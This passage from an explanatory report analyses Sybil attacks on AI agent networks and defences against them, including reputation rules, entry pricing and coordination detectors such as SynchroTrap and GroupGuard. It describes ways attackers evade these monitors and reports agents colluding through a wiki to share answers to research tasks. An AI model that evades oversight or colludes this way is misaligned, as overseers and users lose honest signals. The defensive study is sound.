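The peers that compute the scores also have to be honest. EigenTrust assigns several peers to calculate each other peer's score and settles disagreements by majority vote. The assignment is effectively random, which works well if most identities are honest. But if 80% of identities are fake and three peers calculate each score, the attacker controls a majority of the three about 90% of the time.

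### Praise, complaints and new names

Mutual praise is one of three ways to defeat a score with several identities, and attacking rivals is another. If the score is a simple sum of ratings, complaints about a competitor from five fake customers cancel the praise of five real ones. EigenTrust resists this better because complaints cannot push one peer's trust in another below zero. But a rival's score can fall even without complaints. In the example, B's score fell from 8.9% to 7.5% although nobody had changed their opinion of B.

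The third way is whitewashing, in which a participant with a bad record drops its identity and returns under a new one. Kamvar and colleagues wanted newcomers to have no advantage over peers with poor records, and the minimum trust score of zero largely achieves this. A newcomer and a cheat that everyone distrusts both get zero trust from others, so the cheat gains nothing by changing its name. But this also means that an honest newcomer is trusted no more than a known cheat.

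The three methods also support one another. Mutual praise makes whitewashing cheaper, since the fakes can quickly give the new name a good record.

### The impossibility theorem

EigenTrust relies on people choosing in advance whom to trust. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no useful rule can be Sybil-proof if it instead calculates reputation from the ratings alone and treats all identities alike.

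Their theorem concerns symmetric rules, under which swapping participants' names swaps their scores and changes nothing else. PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages, is symmetric in its basic form. Suppose a symmetric rule ranks seller W above seller X in a network of 11 participants. X creates 11 fakes and has them rate one another exactly as the original 11 did. The network then consists of two identical halves, so a symmetric rule gives the fake in W's position the same score as W. X controls that fake, which ties with W even though no honest participant has rated it.

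A rule can avoid this only by never ranking anyone above anyone else. *Network Economics*, a set of lecture slides (Loiseau, 2016), gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric rule can protect rankings even against an attacker who can add only one identity, rather than copy the whole network.

The theorem assumes that identities are free and that the rule uses only the ratings, so it does not show that every attack on a symmetric rule will be profitable in practice. If each identity costs $200, copying a network of 1,000 participants costs $200,000. The theorem also does not apply to rules that start from a chosen participant, because the attacker cannot copy that starting point. Traupman's *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* therefore calls fully personalised scores necessary for a Sybil-proof system, but the EigenTrust example shows that they are not sufficient.

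### Scores, rankings and totals

A rule protects scores if an attacker cannot use extra identities to get a higher score for any of them. It protects rankings if the attacker cannot use extra identities to overtake anyone who was ahead.

Maximum flow scores each participant by how much trust can reach it from the starting participant. An attacker can't raise a score by adding fake identities, because any trust that reaches them must still pass through the same attack edges, which are the links from honest participants to fake ones.

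According to Loiseau, reputation scores based on the flow of trust do not protect rankings from manipulation. Suppose the starting participant trusts X with 3 units and W with 2, and X trusts W with 3. X's score is 3, and W's is 5, because W receives 2 units directly and 3 through X. If X withdraws its trust from W, W's score falls to 2, so X overtakes W without raising its own score.

*Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) says instead that maximum flow protects both. The disagreement seems to come from different assumptions about the attacker. Stannat and colleagues assume that some other mechanism guarantees honest reports, so X could not withdraw its trust from W. An attacker that can only add identities and links cannot reduce anyone else's flow. In most agent networks, though, participants can presumably withdraw their own ratings.

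PathRank protects both scores and rankings, according to Loiseau. It uses only the shortest path from the starting participant to each other participant, and stronger trust makes a link shorter. Anyone whose shortest path passes through a participant X is farther from the start than X, so X can withdraw trust to harm only participants who already rank below it. The drawback is that PathRank ignores all other paths, so a hundred good references may count for no more than the best one.

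| Rule | Starts from chosen participants | Protects scores | Protects rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic PageRank | No | No | No |
| EigenTrust | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum flow | Yes | Yes | Only if the attacker cannot withdraw trust |
| PathRank | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even PathRank does not protect a vote. Stannat and colleagues note that under maximum flow, an attacker's fakes can each score as high as the attacker. If every agent with a score of at least 3 can vote on the package question, X can vote, and so can five fakes to which X gives strong links. PathRank has the same weakness because fakes with very strong links to X are almost as close to the start as X is. A network that counts votes also has to limit the attacker's total influence, as the flow limits in the previous section do.

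Stannat and colleagues compare the total gain from all of an attacker's identities with the honest work the attacker contributes. They consider an attack strongly beneficial if it brings some gain for no work, or if the ratio of gain to work grows without limit as the attacker adds fake identities. A rule that prevents such attacks limits the attacker's gain to a fixed multiple of its work, though the attacker may still get back several times what it contributes.

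*MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) likewise aims to tolerate Sybil attacks rather than prevent them completely. The paper argues that a decentralised reputation system faces a trade-off between working for many kinds of contribution, needing no trusted party and resisting Sybil attacks. MeritRank makes trust decay, which limits but does not eliminate what fake identities can gain.

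### The cost of cheap new names

A rule that prevents mutual praise may not stop whitewashing, which requires only one identity at a time. Loiseau's slides, which draw on a chapter by Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011), *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, illustrate the problem with a game. In each round, players are paired at random and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both cheat, each gets 0. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other player loses 1.

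If names are permanent, everyone can agree to cheat players with bad records and cooperate with the rest. A player who cheats then gains an extra 1 in the current round but loses 1 in every later round, so players who value the next round at least half as much as the current one do best by cooperating. If players can take new names whenever they like, a cheat can gain 2 in every round by returning each time under a new name with a clean record.

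One solution is for established players to cheat every newcomer once, which the newcomer must accept to become established. A newcomer then loses 1 in the first round instead of gaining 1, so taking a new name leaves a player 2 worse off, which outweighs the extra 1 from cheating. But honest newcomers also end up 2 worse off, while the established player gains only an extra 1, so the group loses 1 for every honest newcomer.

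Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in their 2001 paper *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that this loss is largely unavoidable. They studied a large population whose members eventually leave, occasionally make mistakes and can change their names, so welcoming every newcomer also means welcoming cheats who return under new names. In such a population, no stable pattern of behaviour could sustain significantly more cooperation than one in which newcomers must first accept bad treatment.

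An entry fee can replace the bad treatment of newcomers. In Loiseau's game, a fee slightly above 1 would remove the gain from cheating and returning under a new name, so established players could cooperate with newcomers from the start. Friedman and Resnick also discussed free names that nobody can replace, which resemble the personhood credentials described earlier.

Agents that exist for a single task would never get past the period of distrust unless they shared their principal's reputation.

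### Ratings in the ERC-8004 registries

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened when a large agent network made identities and ratings easy to create. The network uses ERC-8004, a standard for recording both on a blockchain, which launched on Ethereum on January 29, 2026. Any account can rate any agent except one it owns or operates, without posting a stake or showing that it has ever used the agent.

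The researchers collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026, along with linked files, transaction fees and payment records. The standard also provides for independent checks of agents' work, but nobody had deployed that part on the three chains. Many of the 173,473 registered agents appeared to be placeholders. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

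Xiong and colleagues looked for reviewers that might belong to the same party by tracing where their accounts got their first money. Someone has to send each account some of the blockchain's own currency so it can pay transaction fees. The researchers identified each reviewer's first sender, followed the chain of first senders back to its origin, and grouped reviewers with the same origin. They also combined groups across blockchains when the same account had funded reviewers on more than one.

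| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with at least one flagged rating | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
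| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Accounts with the same funder may have different owners. People often fund new accounts from a cryptocurrency exchange, and unrelated customers of one exchange would look connected unless the researchers removed the exchange's accounts. A company that openly runs several automated monitors would also look like a Sybil attacker. The method also misses an attacker who funds each account from a different source, and it excludes accounts first funded by smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain.

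That exclusion left out at least one suspicious group. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 reviewer accounts. Each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 then made no further transactions. In one of the flagged groups, on BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder submitted 21,863 ratings of just 312 agents, about three-quarters of all ratings on that chain. In another, on Ethereum, nine reviewers with the same funder gave three agents a total of 90 ratings, 89% of which were 100.

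Among agents that also had ratings from other reviewers, flagged ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain and by 0.2 on Base. The large BNB Smart Chain group gave a score of 70 almost three-quarters of the time, which looks more like an automated routine than an attempt to promote anyone. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the ratings were not independent than that the reviewers wanted to deceive. Even without intent to deceive, the lack of independence makes the number of ratings misleading to an agent looking up a score.

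Xiong and colleagues found little evidence that reviewers had dealt with the agents they rated. At least 98.7% of ratings on each chain had neither proof of payment nor a link to a completed task. Reviewers may have paid without recording it, so the researchers also searched for payments on Base of the type used by x402, a payment system for agents. Only 6.2% of reviewers had made such a payment to any recipient during the study.

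The scores were also easy to move. The registry's summary function takes a plain average and accepts extremely large positive or negative numbers, so one extreme rating could bring the most-rated agent, with 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, down to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but scores would still be easy to raise. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 could reach 90 with four more ratings of 100, which would cost about one cent on Base. The median agent needed only one such rating to reach 90, at a cost of $0.0027 on Base. The median agent with traceable payments had received $0.70, 259 times as much.

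ERC-8004's designers warn in the specification that unfiltered ratings are vulnerable to Sybil attacks. They expect users to choose which reviewers to count instead of treating the plain average as a finished reputation score. They also anticipate separate services that rate the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that these did not yet exist. The researchers did not measure whether manipulated scores had caused anyone to lose money.

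### Repairing the registry

Some of the study's recommendations would make the data easier for honest users to interpret but would not stop a Sybil attack. The registry should have a standard test for whether an agent is active, and discovery tools should hide inactive ones. Each rating label should have a defined unit and range, because the same average can currently mix scores out of 5, scores out of 100 and monthly revenue in dollars.

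Xiong and colleagues also recommend replacing the average with a median or a trimmed average and limiting how much each reviewer can contribute. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent up to 1,181 times. A median prevents a few extreme ratings from deciding the score, but it works only while most ratings are honest. On two chains, over 90% of ratings came from flagged reviewers, so the median would usually be a flagged reviewer's rating.

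Another recommendation is to require evidence of a real transaction, or at least to show ratings with such evidence separately from those without it. This would stop an attacker from rating rivals it had never paid. It would do less against mutual praise, since the attacker's fake customers can buy from the attacker's own agent. The money then returns to the attacker, who loses only the fees. Evidence of payment is therefore more useful when the attacker cannot recover part of the payment.

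The study also proposes making influence more expensive as the value at stake grows, either by requiring deposits that reviewers can lose after a dispute or by weighting ratings according to the money spent. It also recommends limiting influence per principal instead of per account. The registry could group reviewers by verified identity or shared funder, cap each group's influence and extend the ban on self-rating to the whole group. Shared funding is useful for studying past ratings, but once the rule is published, attackers could avoid it by funding their accounts separately. Verified identities would be harder to get around.

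### When an agent gains by spending its reputation

An agent that earned its score honestly may still cheat later. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models reputation as capital with two parts: how good the ratings are and how long a record supports them. Improving either attracts more business. At each point, the agent can provide good service, which takes effort but preserves its reputation, or cheat its current customers and start again from a worse position.

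Cheating is profitable if the immediate gain exceeds the future income lost plus the cost of a new identity. Suppose an agent earns a profit of $50 a week and holds $2,000 of its customers' money. A new identity costs $20 and earns nothing for ten weeks, after which it is as profitable as the old one. Ignoring the small discount on later income, cheating brings in $2,000 and costs the agent $520, for a gain of $1,480. If rebuilding took a year, the lost income alone would be $2,600, and the agent would do better to stay honest.

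A better reputation can strengthen or weaken an agent's temptation to cheat. It increases the agent's future income, but it also leads customers to entrust the agent with more money at once. If the agent in the example now holds $4,000 but its weekly profit has not grown as quickly, even the prospect of spending a year rebuilding its reputation may not deter it from taking the money.

An attacker can combine different attacks to reduce the time lost to rebuilding a reputation. At the median price on Base, a new identity could buy 100 ratings for about 27 cents. If customers accept those ratings, the ten weeks might shrink to a few days. An attacker could also build up a replacement before abandoning the old identity and lose almost no income. Gatta and colleagues leave such parallel identities for later work, so their model probably understates how easily an attacker can recover.

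An attacker may also be able to buy an existing reputation. ERC-8004 identities are transferable tokens, and the registry records ratings under the agent's identity number. A buyer can therefore take over a long record without having done the work behind it.

A stake makes cheating less profitable if the network can take it from an agent that cheats. In the original example, any stake above $1,480 would remove the gain if the network always detected the cheating and took the whole stake. If it did so only half the time, the stake would have to be twice as large. Gatta and colleagues also point out that stakes make honest work more expensive, which can affect how much effort an agent puts into its service even if it never cheats.

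### Reputation for costly or bound identities

Reputation becomes more useful once another defence limits the number of identities. If each agent's credential can be traced to a single principal, a network can attach reputation to that principal and ignore praise between the principal's own agents. It can also treat newcomers better, because a principal can no longer hide its record by renaming an agent.

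Reputation can then distinguish good principals from bad ones, which identity checks cannot do. In the package example, one vote per principal gives a careful reviewer and a careless one equal influence. Suppose the network has enough past answers to show that one peer is right 90% of the time and the others 70%. If their errors are independent, the better peer's answer should multiply the odds by 9, compared with 7/3 for an ordinary peer's, so it is worth about 2.6 ordinary answers.

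A peer's accuracy record is reliable only if the network later learns the correct answers and collects each peer's answer before revealing the others. Otherwise, an agent could build a good record by copying the majority on easy questions and save its one false answer for a question worth $1,000. Recent accuracy on minor questions should therefore give a peer only limited influence over a major one.

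An agent's own experience is harder to fake than ratings from strangers. If it has bought from a seller 20 times and checked the results, no number of Sybil identities can change that history. This helps only with familiar counterparties, but those accounted for most of the transfers in the AgentValve data. Agents could rely on direct experience with them and use shared ratings mainly for first transactions with new ones, with small amounts at risk.

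Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, shows that reputation based on shared experience can also come with a formal guarantee. Each honest user's worst-case loss under the protocol grows more slowly than the average number of interactions, so the loss per interaction falls over time. Because the protocol limits the damage per malicious user, it is most useful against an attacker with many identities if something else restricts how many identities one party can control.

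Binding also changes the temptation that Gatta and colleagues describe. If the principal of the agent that could steal $2,000 can never return under a new name, the theft costs the principal $50 a week for as long as they would otherwise have stayed in business. Cheating then pays only if the principal expected to leave within 40 weeks, so theft is still a real risk when the principal is a failing company or someone who has rented out a credential they never intended to use.

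## Can fake agents be caught by how fast they arrive and how alike they act?

An attacker who wants many identities usually wants them quickly and gives them all the same job. A network can look for signs of both without knowing who controls the identities. The simplest precaution is to limit how fast identities can join and how often they can post.

Moltbook started with no limit on registrations. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security firm Wiz, which examined the site's database, found that anyone could register millions of agents automatically. Wiz researcher Gal Nagli told Fortune (2026) that registering a million would take minutes. A limit of 1,000 registrations a day would stretch that to almost three years, but an attacker could fill all 1,000 places every day and shut out honest newcomers. Separate limits for each internet address would prevent that, although many honest agents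 share a cloud provider's addresses and an attacker can rent more.

Posting limits restrict each identity after it has joined. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes two spam campaigns on Moltbook on January 31, 2026, in which two accounts, probably run by one operator, produced 7,179 posts. A limit of one post per account every half hour would have held them to 96 posts that day. An attacker with 150 accounts could still have made all 7,179 posts under that limit, so a posting limit is of little use without a limit on joining. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, recommends combining limits on new identities with registration costs for operators and detection of suspicious behaviour.

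A network can also raise an alarm when arrivals suddenly increase. Suppose 100 honest agents join in a typical hour, and the alarm goes off at 150. An attacker could add about 20 fakes an hour, or nearly 500 a day, without triggering it on most days. A company that started 60 honest agents at once probably would trigger it. A new platform has no typical hour to compare with. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered on Moltbook in its first 72 hours.

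### An entry price that rises with demand

When many identities are joining at once, a network can require each newcomer to use more of a resource, such as computing work, instead of blocking them. *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn*, by Diksha Gupta, Jared Saia and Maxwell Young, describes a system called Ergo that does this. Each newcomer must use 1 unit of the resource, plus 1 more for every identity that has joined recently, meaning within the average time between honest arrivals. If one honest agent joins per hour, Ergo counts arrivals in the past hour.

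Ergo cannot distinguish honest arrivals from fake ones, so it estimates the honest arrival rate from how long a large part of the membership takes to change. In simulations, the estimate stayed between 0.08 and 4 times the true rate, even under attack. Ergo also re-tests everyone at once whenever arrivals and departures since the last test exceed one-eleventh of the membership. Each identity must then spend one more unit or leave.

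Suppose a network has 11,000 honest members, and one more joins each hour. Every 1,000 arrivals and departures trigger a re-test that costs the members about $11,000 in total, so each fake arrival costs them about $11.

| Fake arrivals | Attacker's entry cost | Highest price for an honest newcomer | Extra re-testing cost for honest members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in one hour | $5,050 | $101 | $1,100 |
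| 200 in one hour | $20,100 | $201 | $2,200 |
| One an hour for 100 hours | about $200 | $2 | $1,100 |

Doubling the number of fakes in an hour makes the attacker use four times as much of the resource consumed by the tests, while honest agents use only twice as much. Gupta, Saia and Young prove that if an attacker uses the resource at a rate T and honest agents join at a rate J, honest agents use it at a rate of O(√(TJ) + J). The O means "up to a constant factor", and that factor grows steeply if honest arrivals are irregular. In a large attack, an attacker who uses 100 times as much therefore raises honest agents' use only about tenfold. Ergo also keeps fakes below one-sixth of the membership, provided the attacker holds at most one-eighteenth of the resource.

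The researchers simulated Ergo using arrival and departure patterns from four peer-to-peer networks, including Bitcoin. In the largest attacks, honest identities used up to about 100 times fewer resources than under earlier defences. Adding a classifier that correctly judged 98% of newcomers increased this reduction to up to 1,000 times.

A patient attacker pays much less, as the last row of the table shows. By adding one fake an hour, it saves about $4,850 but has to wait four days, and honest members end up spending more than it does. Each re-test costs it another $100, but with one honest arrival and one departure an hour, re-tests happen only about every three weeks. The main drawback for the attacker is the delay, because it has to prepare days in advance and cannot flood a vote that opens the same day.

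An attacker who needs only a few fakes saves little by registering them slowly. Seven fakes, the attacker's best number in the package vote if registration closes first, would cost $28 all at once or $14 at one an hour. A rising price also penalises honest companies that start many agents together. A company that started 500 at once would pay $125,250, as much as an attacker with 500 fakes. Charging once per principal would solve this, but only if the network could tell which agents shared a principal.

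### Accounts that act in step

Once identities have joined, a network can compare what they do. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, describe SynchroTrap, which Facebook used to find accounts that repeatedly did the same things at about the same time:

1. SynchroTrap records the time of each action and either the internet address it came from or its target, such as a page the account "liked".
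2. Two accounts' actions match if they share that address or target and happen within a set period, such as an hour.
3. Over a longer period, such as a week, SynchroTrap divides the number of matches by the total number of distinct actions. If two accounts each took ten actions and eight matched, their similarity would be 8/(10 + 10 − 8), or 67%.
4. It links pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold, and treats each connected group as a cluster. Facebook discarded clusters of fewer than 200 accounts.

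Cao and colleagues give two economic reasons why fake accounts act together. Attackers run many accounts from a limited number of machines, and their customers want results by a deadline, such as a certain number of "likes" within a few days.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram, involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's security staff checked random samples and confirmed that at least 99% of the accounts were malicious in each of the five activities SynchroTrap monitored. In each activity, Facebook's other defences had missed at least 70% of these accounts. The samples do not show how many malicious accounts SynchroTrap missed.

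Among the accounts staff reviewed for promoting malicious apps, 29% were fake and 64% belonged to real users whom attackers had deceived or infected with malware. Entry fees and identity checks miss these real users' accounts, but detection based on behaviour can catch them if they start acting together.

### When most alarms are false

SynchroTrap's precision is remarkable because a typical campaign involved at most a few thousand of Facebook's more than 600 million daily users. When fakes are this rare, even an accurate detector usually flags more honest accounts than fake ones.

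Suppose 100 of a network's 10,000 agents are fake, and a detector catches 95% of fakes but wrongly flags 5% of honest agents. It correctly flags 95 fakes, but it also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest agents. Only 95 of the 590 flagged agents, or about 16%, are fake. The same detector looks much better where fakes are common:

| Share of agents that are fake | Fakes flagged | Honest agents flagged | Flagged agents that are fake |
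|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 40% | 3,800 | 300 | 93% |

In the first row, 99% of the flagged agents would be fake only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than about one honest agent in 10,000. If a second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, both tests would flag about 90 fakes and 25 honest agents, so 78% of the agents flagged twice would be fake. But two tests that both rely on timing would probably make many of the same mistakes.

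Facebook kept false alarms rare by requiring large groups, since two unrelated people may happen to act alike for a week but 200 are very unlikely to. The same rule would miss all 100 fakes in this example, even if they acted in unison. Five fakes are enough to overturn the average package vote.

### Honest agents that look like fakes

Facebook could also rely on ordinary users acting at different times and from different addresses, but honest agents are often much more alike. Li says that agents built with OpenClaw, the software behind many Moltbook accounts, wake on a regular "heartbeat", typically every four hours or more, to read the site and perhaps post.

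Suppose two unrelated agents each log in every four hours from the same cloud address. If their schedules started at random times, there is a 50% chance that their logins always fall within an hour of each other, in which case a one-hour matching window would give them a similarity of 100%. Because SynchroTrap groups accounts linked by a chain of similar pairs, 20 such agents would almost certainly form one cluster, and 200 would meet Facebook's minimum cluster size. Moltbook's agents were less regular than this. Li found steady intervals between posts for only 15% of agents that had posted at least five times, and attributed irregular posting to people prompting their agents.

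Two attempts to identify coordinated accounts on Moltbook got very different results, using different samples and different tests. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) flagged 66.1% of 174,458 agents as "puppets", while *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found at least one sign of coordination in 13.7% of 27,270 agents. Most of the first paper's flags came from two signals: posting at least three times with gaps of less than a second, which applied to 98,504 agents, and near-duplicate text, which applied to 80,960. Rapid posting shows that an account is automated, which is normal on a site for agents. A manual check of 200 flagged accounts confirmed 94% of them, but a person reading an account's posts can recognise automation more easily than a shared owner.

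Duplicate text can also have an innocent explanation. The largest apparent operation in *Agents in the Wild* consisted of 2,411 identical commands to create a digital token, posted under 136 agent names. One party may have controlled all the names, but such commands have a fixed format, so separate owners would also have posted identical text. Agents that share a model or a template can also produce similar reports.

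Few agents acted in the close synchrony that timing detectors are designed to find. Only 27 of the 174,458 agents belonged to groups of more than ten that posted in the same thread within five seconds, and *Agents in the Wild* found 160 pairs with closely correlated posting times. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) used a looser definition of coordination, in which several agents comment or vote on the same item within a set number of minutes. More than 98% of these episodes lasted less than a day, so a method based on a week of repeated behaviour would have little data to use. Mukherjee and colleagues warn that such coordination can be harmless and that their labels do not establish which agents were malicious. They also warn that detectors often perform better in tests than in use, because random samples for training and testing come from the same communities and periods.

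Timing can also fail to reveal real coordination. In mid-2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models used a small German wiki as a message board to pass one another answers to research tasks. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) tested whether different agents edited the same pages close together in time more often than chance would predict. The first result looked highly significant, but only because the analysis had excluded pairs of edits by the same agent. After the correction, the test showed the opposite pattern, with individual agents making several edits in a row. Yet the agents' messages clearly showed that they were coordinating.

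A patient attacker can avoid synchrony. Cao and colleagues proved an upper limit on how many accounts could act from one address or on one target without SynchroTrap grouping them. But with one-hour periods over a week, their formula gives a limit of about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts. The true limit should be lower, but nobody has calculated it. For the package vote, the attacker could space five answers five hours apart, over 20 hours. A network could prevent this by accepting answers for only ten minutes, but then the honest answers would arrive together too.

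### GroupGuard

A detector can also examine how agents treat one another in a discussion. *GroupGuard* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this in three stages.

In GroupGuard's first stage, an auditor agent labels each message as support, questioning or plain information, and builds a graph of who supports and who questions whom. To detect fake consensus, it looks for groups whose members often support one another and question outsiders who disagree. Each group's suspicion score weights these two patterns equally. GroupGuard also looks for groups that gang up on one agent or reject everything outsiders say.

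Suspects then answer multiple-choice questions about how they would behave. One question describes a colleague who criticises the agent's schedule in a group chat. Thanking the colleague counts as harmless, while gathering allies to rebut the criticism counts as a sign of collusion. GroupGuard selects the questions beforehand, keeping those that best separate known attackers from honest agents in a simulation. It permanently cuts the outgoing links of any agent whose answers suggest collusion, so the others no longer receive its messages.

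In the main tests, groups of five agents, two of them attackers, discussed each question for up to three rounds. The groups answered 100 questions from each of five datasets: one on general knowledge, three on mathematics and one on programming. Without a defence, attackers who created a fake consensus misled the groups in 46% to 54% of cases, depending on the model.

GroupGuard's average detection accuracy for fake consensus was 83.2% with DeepSeek-V3.1, 82.6% with Qwen3-32B and 71.2% with the larger Qwen3-235B. Its best average in the main comparison, 88%, was against attackers who rejected everything outsiders said. G-safeguard, an earlier detector that must be trained on labelled data, came within about a percentage point of GroupGuard on fake consensus with all three models. GroupGuard's main advantage there is that it needs no such training.

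Tao and colleagues also tested four network shapes. For fake consensus, accuracy was 83.2% when every agent could talk to every other, 82.4% in a layered network, 85.6% in a mesh and 91% in a star. In groups of 10 and 20 agents, GroupGuard raised the accuracy of the group's answers under a fake-consensus attack from 53–58% to about 84%.

In one comparison, monitoring alone detected fake consensus with 63.4% accuracy, and adding the questions raised this to 83.2%. If accuracy is the share of agents classified correctly, a detector that flagged nobody would score 60%, because three of the five agents were honest. Monitoring also has difficulty telling honest majorities from fake ones. In the package example, seven agents that correctly answer "unsafe" might well support one another and question the three that disagree.

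Attackers made up about 40% of each group, far more than in the 1% example. GroupGuard's published precision and recall imply that it flagged about 89% of attackers and 15% of honest agents in the fake-consensus tests. At the same rates, in a network with 100 fakes among 10,000 agents, GroupGuard would flag about 89 fakes and 1,460 honest agents, so only about 6% of the flagged agents would be fake.

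GroupGuard has not been tested against attackers that know how it works and adapt to it. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that such attackers might imitate honest behaviour or add noise to the interaction graph. An attacker could also give harmless answers to questions it recognised as tests. Tao and colleagues report no false-alarm rates for groups without attackers and no tests in which new identities join during a discussion. Some collusion may leave too little public evidence for any monitor to detect. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) found that even a monitor that read every agent's public position caught only 5% of collusion attempts before the vote, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

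### What to do with a suspect

Simple detection can still stop careless attackers. Li found that four accounts had produced 32% of all Moltbook comments, posting them less than a second apart. After the platform intervened, their share fell to 0.5%.

Detection also helps a network undo a campaign's damage. Facebook gave suspicious accounts a CAPTCHA or a similar challenge, reviewed their posts and cancelled only the actions that matched those of other accounts in the cluster. This protected the genuine activity of captured accounts. Between 5% and 15% of detected accounts were caught more than once, partly because some passed the challenge and attacked again.

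SynchroTrap did not work in real time, so these corrections came after the fact. An agent network can recalculate a rating a week later, but if an agent installs malware that steals a password, the network cannot undo the theft. Delaying decisions such as whether to install software gives a detector more time to find a group of fake agents, but it also makes honest agents wait.

Excluding honest agents can be costly too. If the 495 honest agents in the base-rate example each earned $50 a week, suspending them would cost their principals $24,750 a week. Mistakes would fall repeatedly on agents that share a cheap host or a popular template. An attacker could also try to get honest rivals excluded by making its fakes act in step with them. Permanent removal, as in GroupGuard, leaves no way to correct these mistakes.

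A network can reduce the harm by treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. It can ask a suspect for a credential or a refundable deposit, and let its principal appeal to a person. Meanwhile, it can count a suspicious cluster as one participant. Honest agents grouped by mistake would lose some influence but could keep working while their principals appealed.

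## Can an agent tell copies from independent reports by reading them?

SynchroTrap and GroupGuard look for identities that act together. But unrelated senders can all repeat a single source, so an agent deciding what to believe has to count separate sources of evidence as well as identities.

Suppose an agent has no view about the software package, and five peers tell it that the package is unsafe. Each peer is right 70% of the time. If all five checked the package independently, each report multiplies the odds that it is unsafe by 7/3, so the odds become (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, and the agent should be 98.6% confident. If one peer checked and the other four repeated its answer, the agent has only one independent report and should be 70% confident. If all five belong to an attacker who would say "unsafe" whatever the package contained, the agent should stay at 50%.

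Counting one vote per principal would reduce the attacker's five reports to one. But five honest principals may all be passing on the same security bulletin, and their reports would still count as five votes.

### When another report adds nothing

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) gives a definition that covers both honest repetition and deliberate fakes, based on a report's evidence root, the original observation or document from which it derives. Three analysts might predict that a firm will default, one after studying its accounts, another its bank payments and the third its suppliers. Three others might write quite different arguments that all derive from the same credit-rating report. Each group produces three reports, but the first has three evidence roots and the second has one.

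Let Θ be the unknown fact, R the reports an agent already holds and Z a new report. Bara calls Z an "epistemic Sybil extension" if

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0.

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much Z reduces uncertainty about Θ, on average, for someone who already knows R. If it is zero, the agent's confidence should not change, regardless of the sender's identity, wording or motive. An honest summary may add nothing, while a report that matches an earlier one word for word can add a lot if its author made a separate observation.

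Reports that derive only from one root cannot contain more information about Θ than the root itself, by the data-processing inequality from information theory. Later reports may still add something that the first one left out. Bara also points out that a language model has knowledge from training, so a model asked only to reword a report may correct a mistake in it and so add new information.

### A proof that the reports are not enough

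Bara proves that no rule can be right about both copies and independent reports if it uses only the reports themselves:

1. Suppose the package is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each report is right with probability p, which is above one half. Two reports say "unsafe".
2. If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability that the package is unsafe is p.
3. If the reports are independent, both are right with probability p² and both are wrong with probability (1 − p)². Since they agree, the probability that the package is unsafe is p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), which is higher than p.
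4. The agent sees the same two reports in both cases, so the rule must give the same answer in both. That answer cannot equal two different numbers.

With p = 0.7, the correct answers are 0.700 for a copy and 0.49/0.58, or 0.845, for independent reports. The best compromise, halfway between them, is wrong by about 0.072 in either case. Choosing an answer at random does not reduce the average error below 0.072 in both cases at once. With the five reports from the earlier example, the correct answers are 0.700 and 0.986, so any rule must be wrong by at least 0.143 in one of the cases.

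The agent could instead estimate how often peers copy. If it knew that the second peer copied half the time, the correct confidence after two matching reports would be 75.3%, and that confidence would be right on average. But this works only if the rate of copying is stable, and an attacker can change the rate by saving its copies for the question that matters most.

### What repeated readings are worth

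It would also be a mistake to count every group of reports with the same root as a single report. Suppose a memo states a company's revenue slightly wrongly, and several agents each work out a figure from the memo and add small errors of their own. Let σ² be the variance, or average squared size, of the memo's error, and ν² the variance of each agent's own error. If the agents' errors are independent, the average of m figures has an error variance of

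σ² + ν²/m.

More readers reduce the second term, but no number of readers can reduce the first, because they all start from the same memo.

To find out how many independent reports would be equally accurate, suppose each report had its own memo. The average of k such reports would have an error variance of (σ² + ν²)/k. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for k gives the effective number of reports:

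k = m / (1 + ρ(m − 1)), where ρ = σ²/(σ² + ν²).

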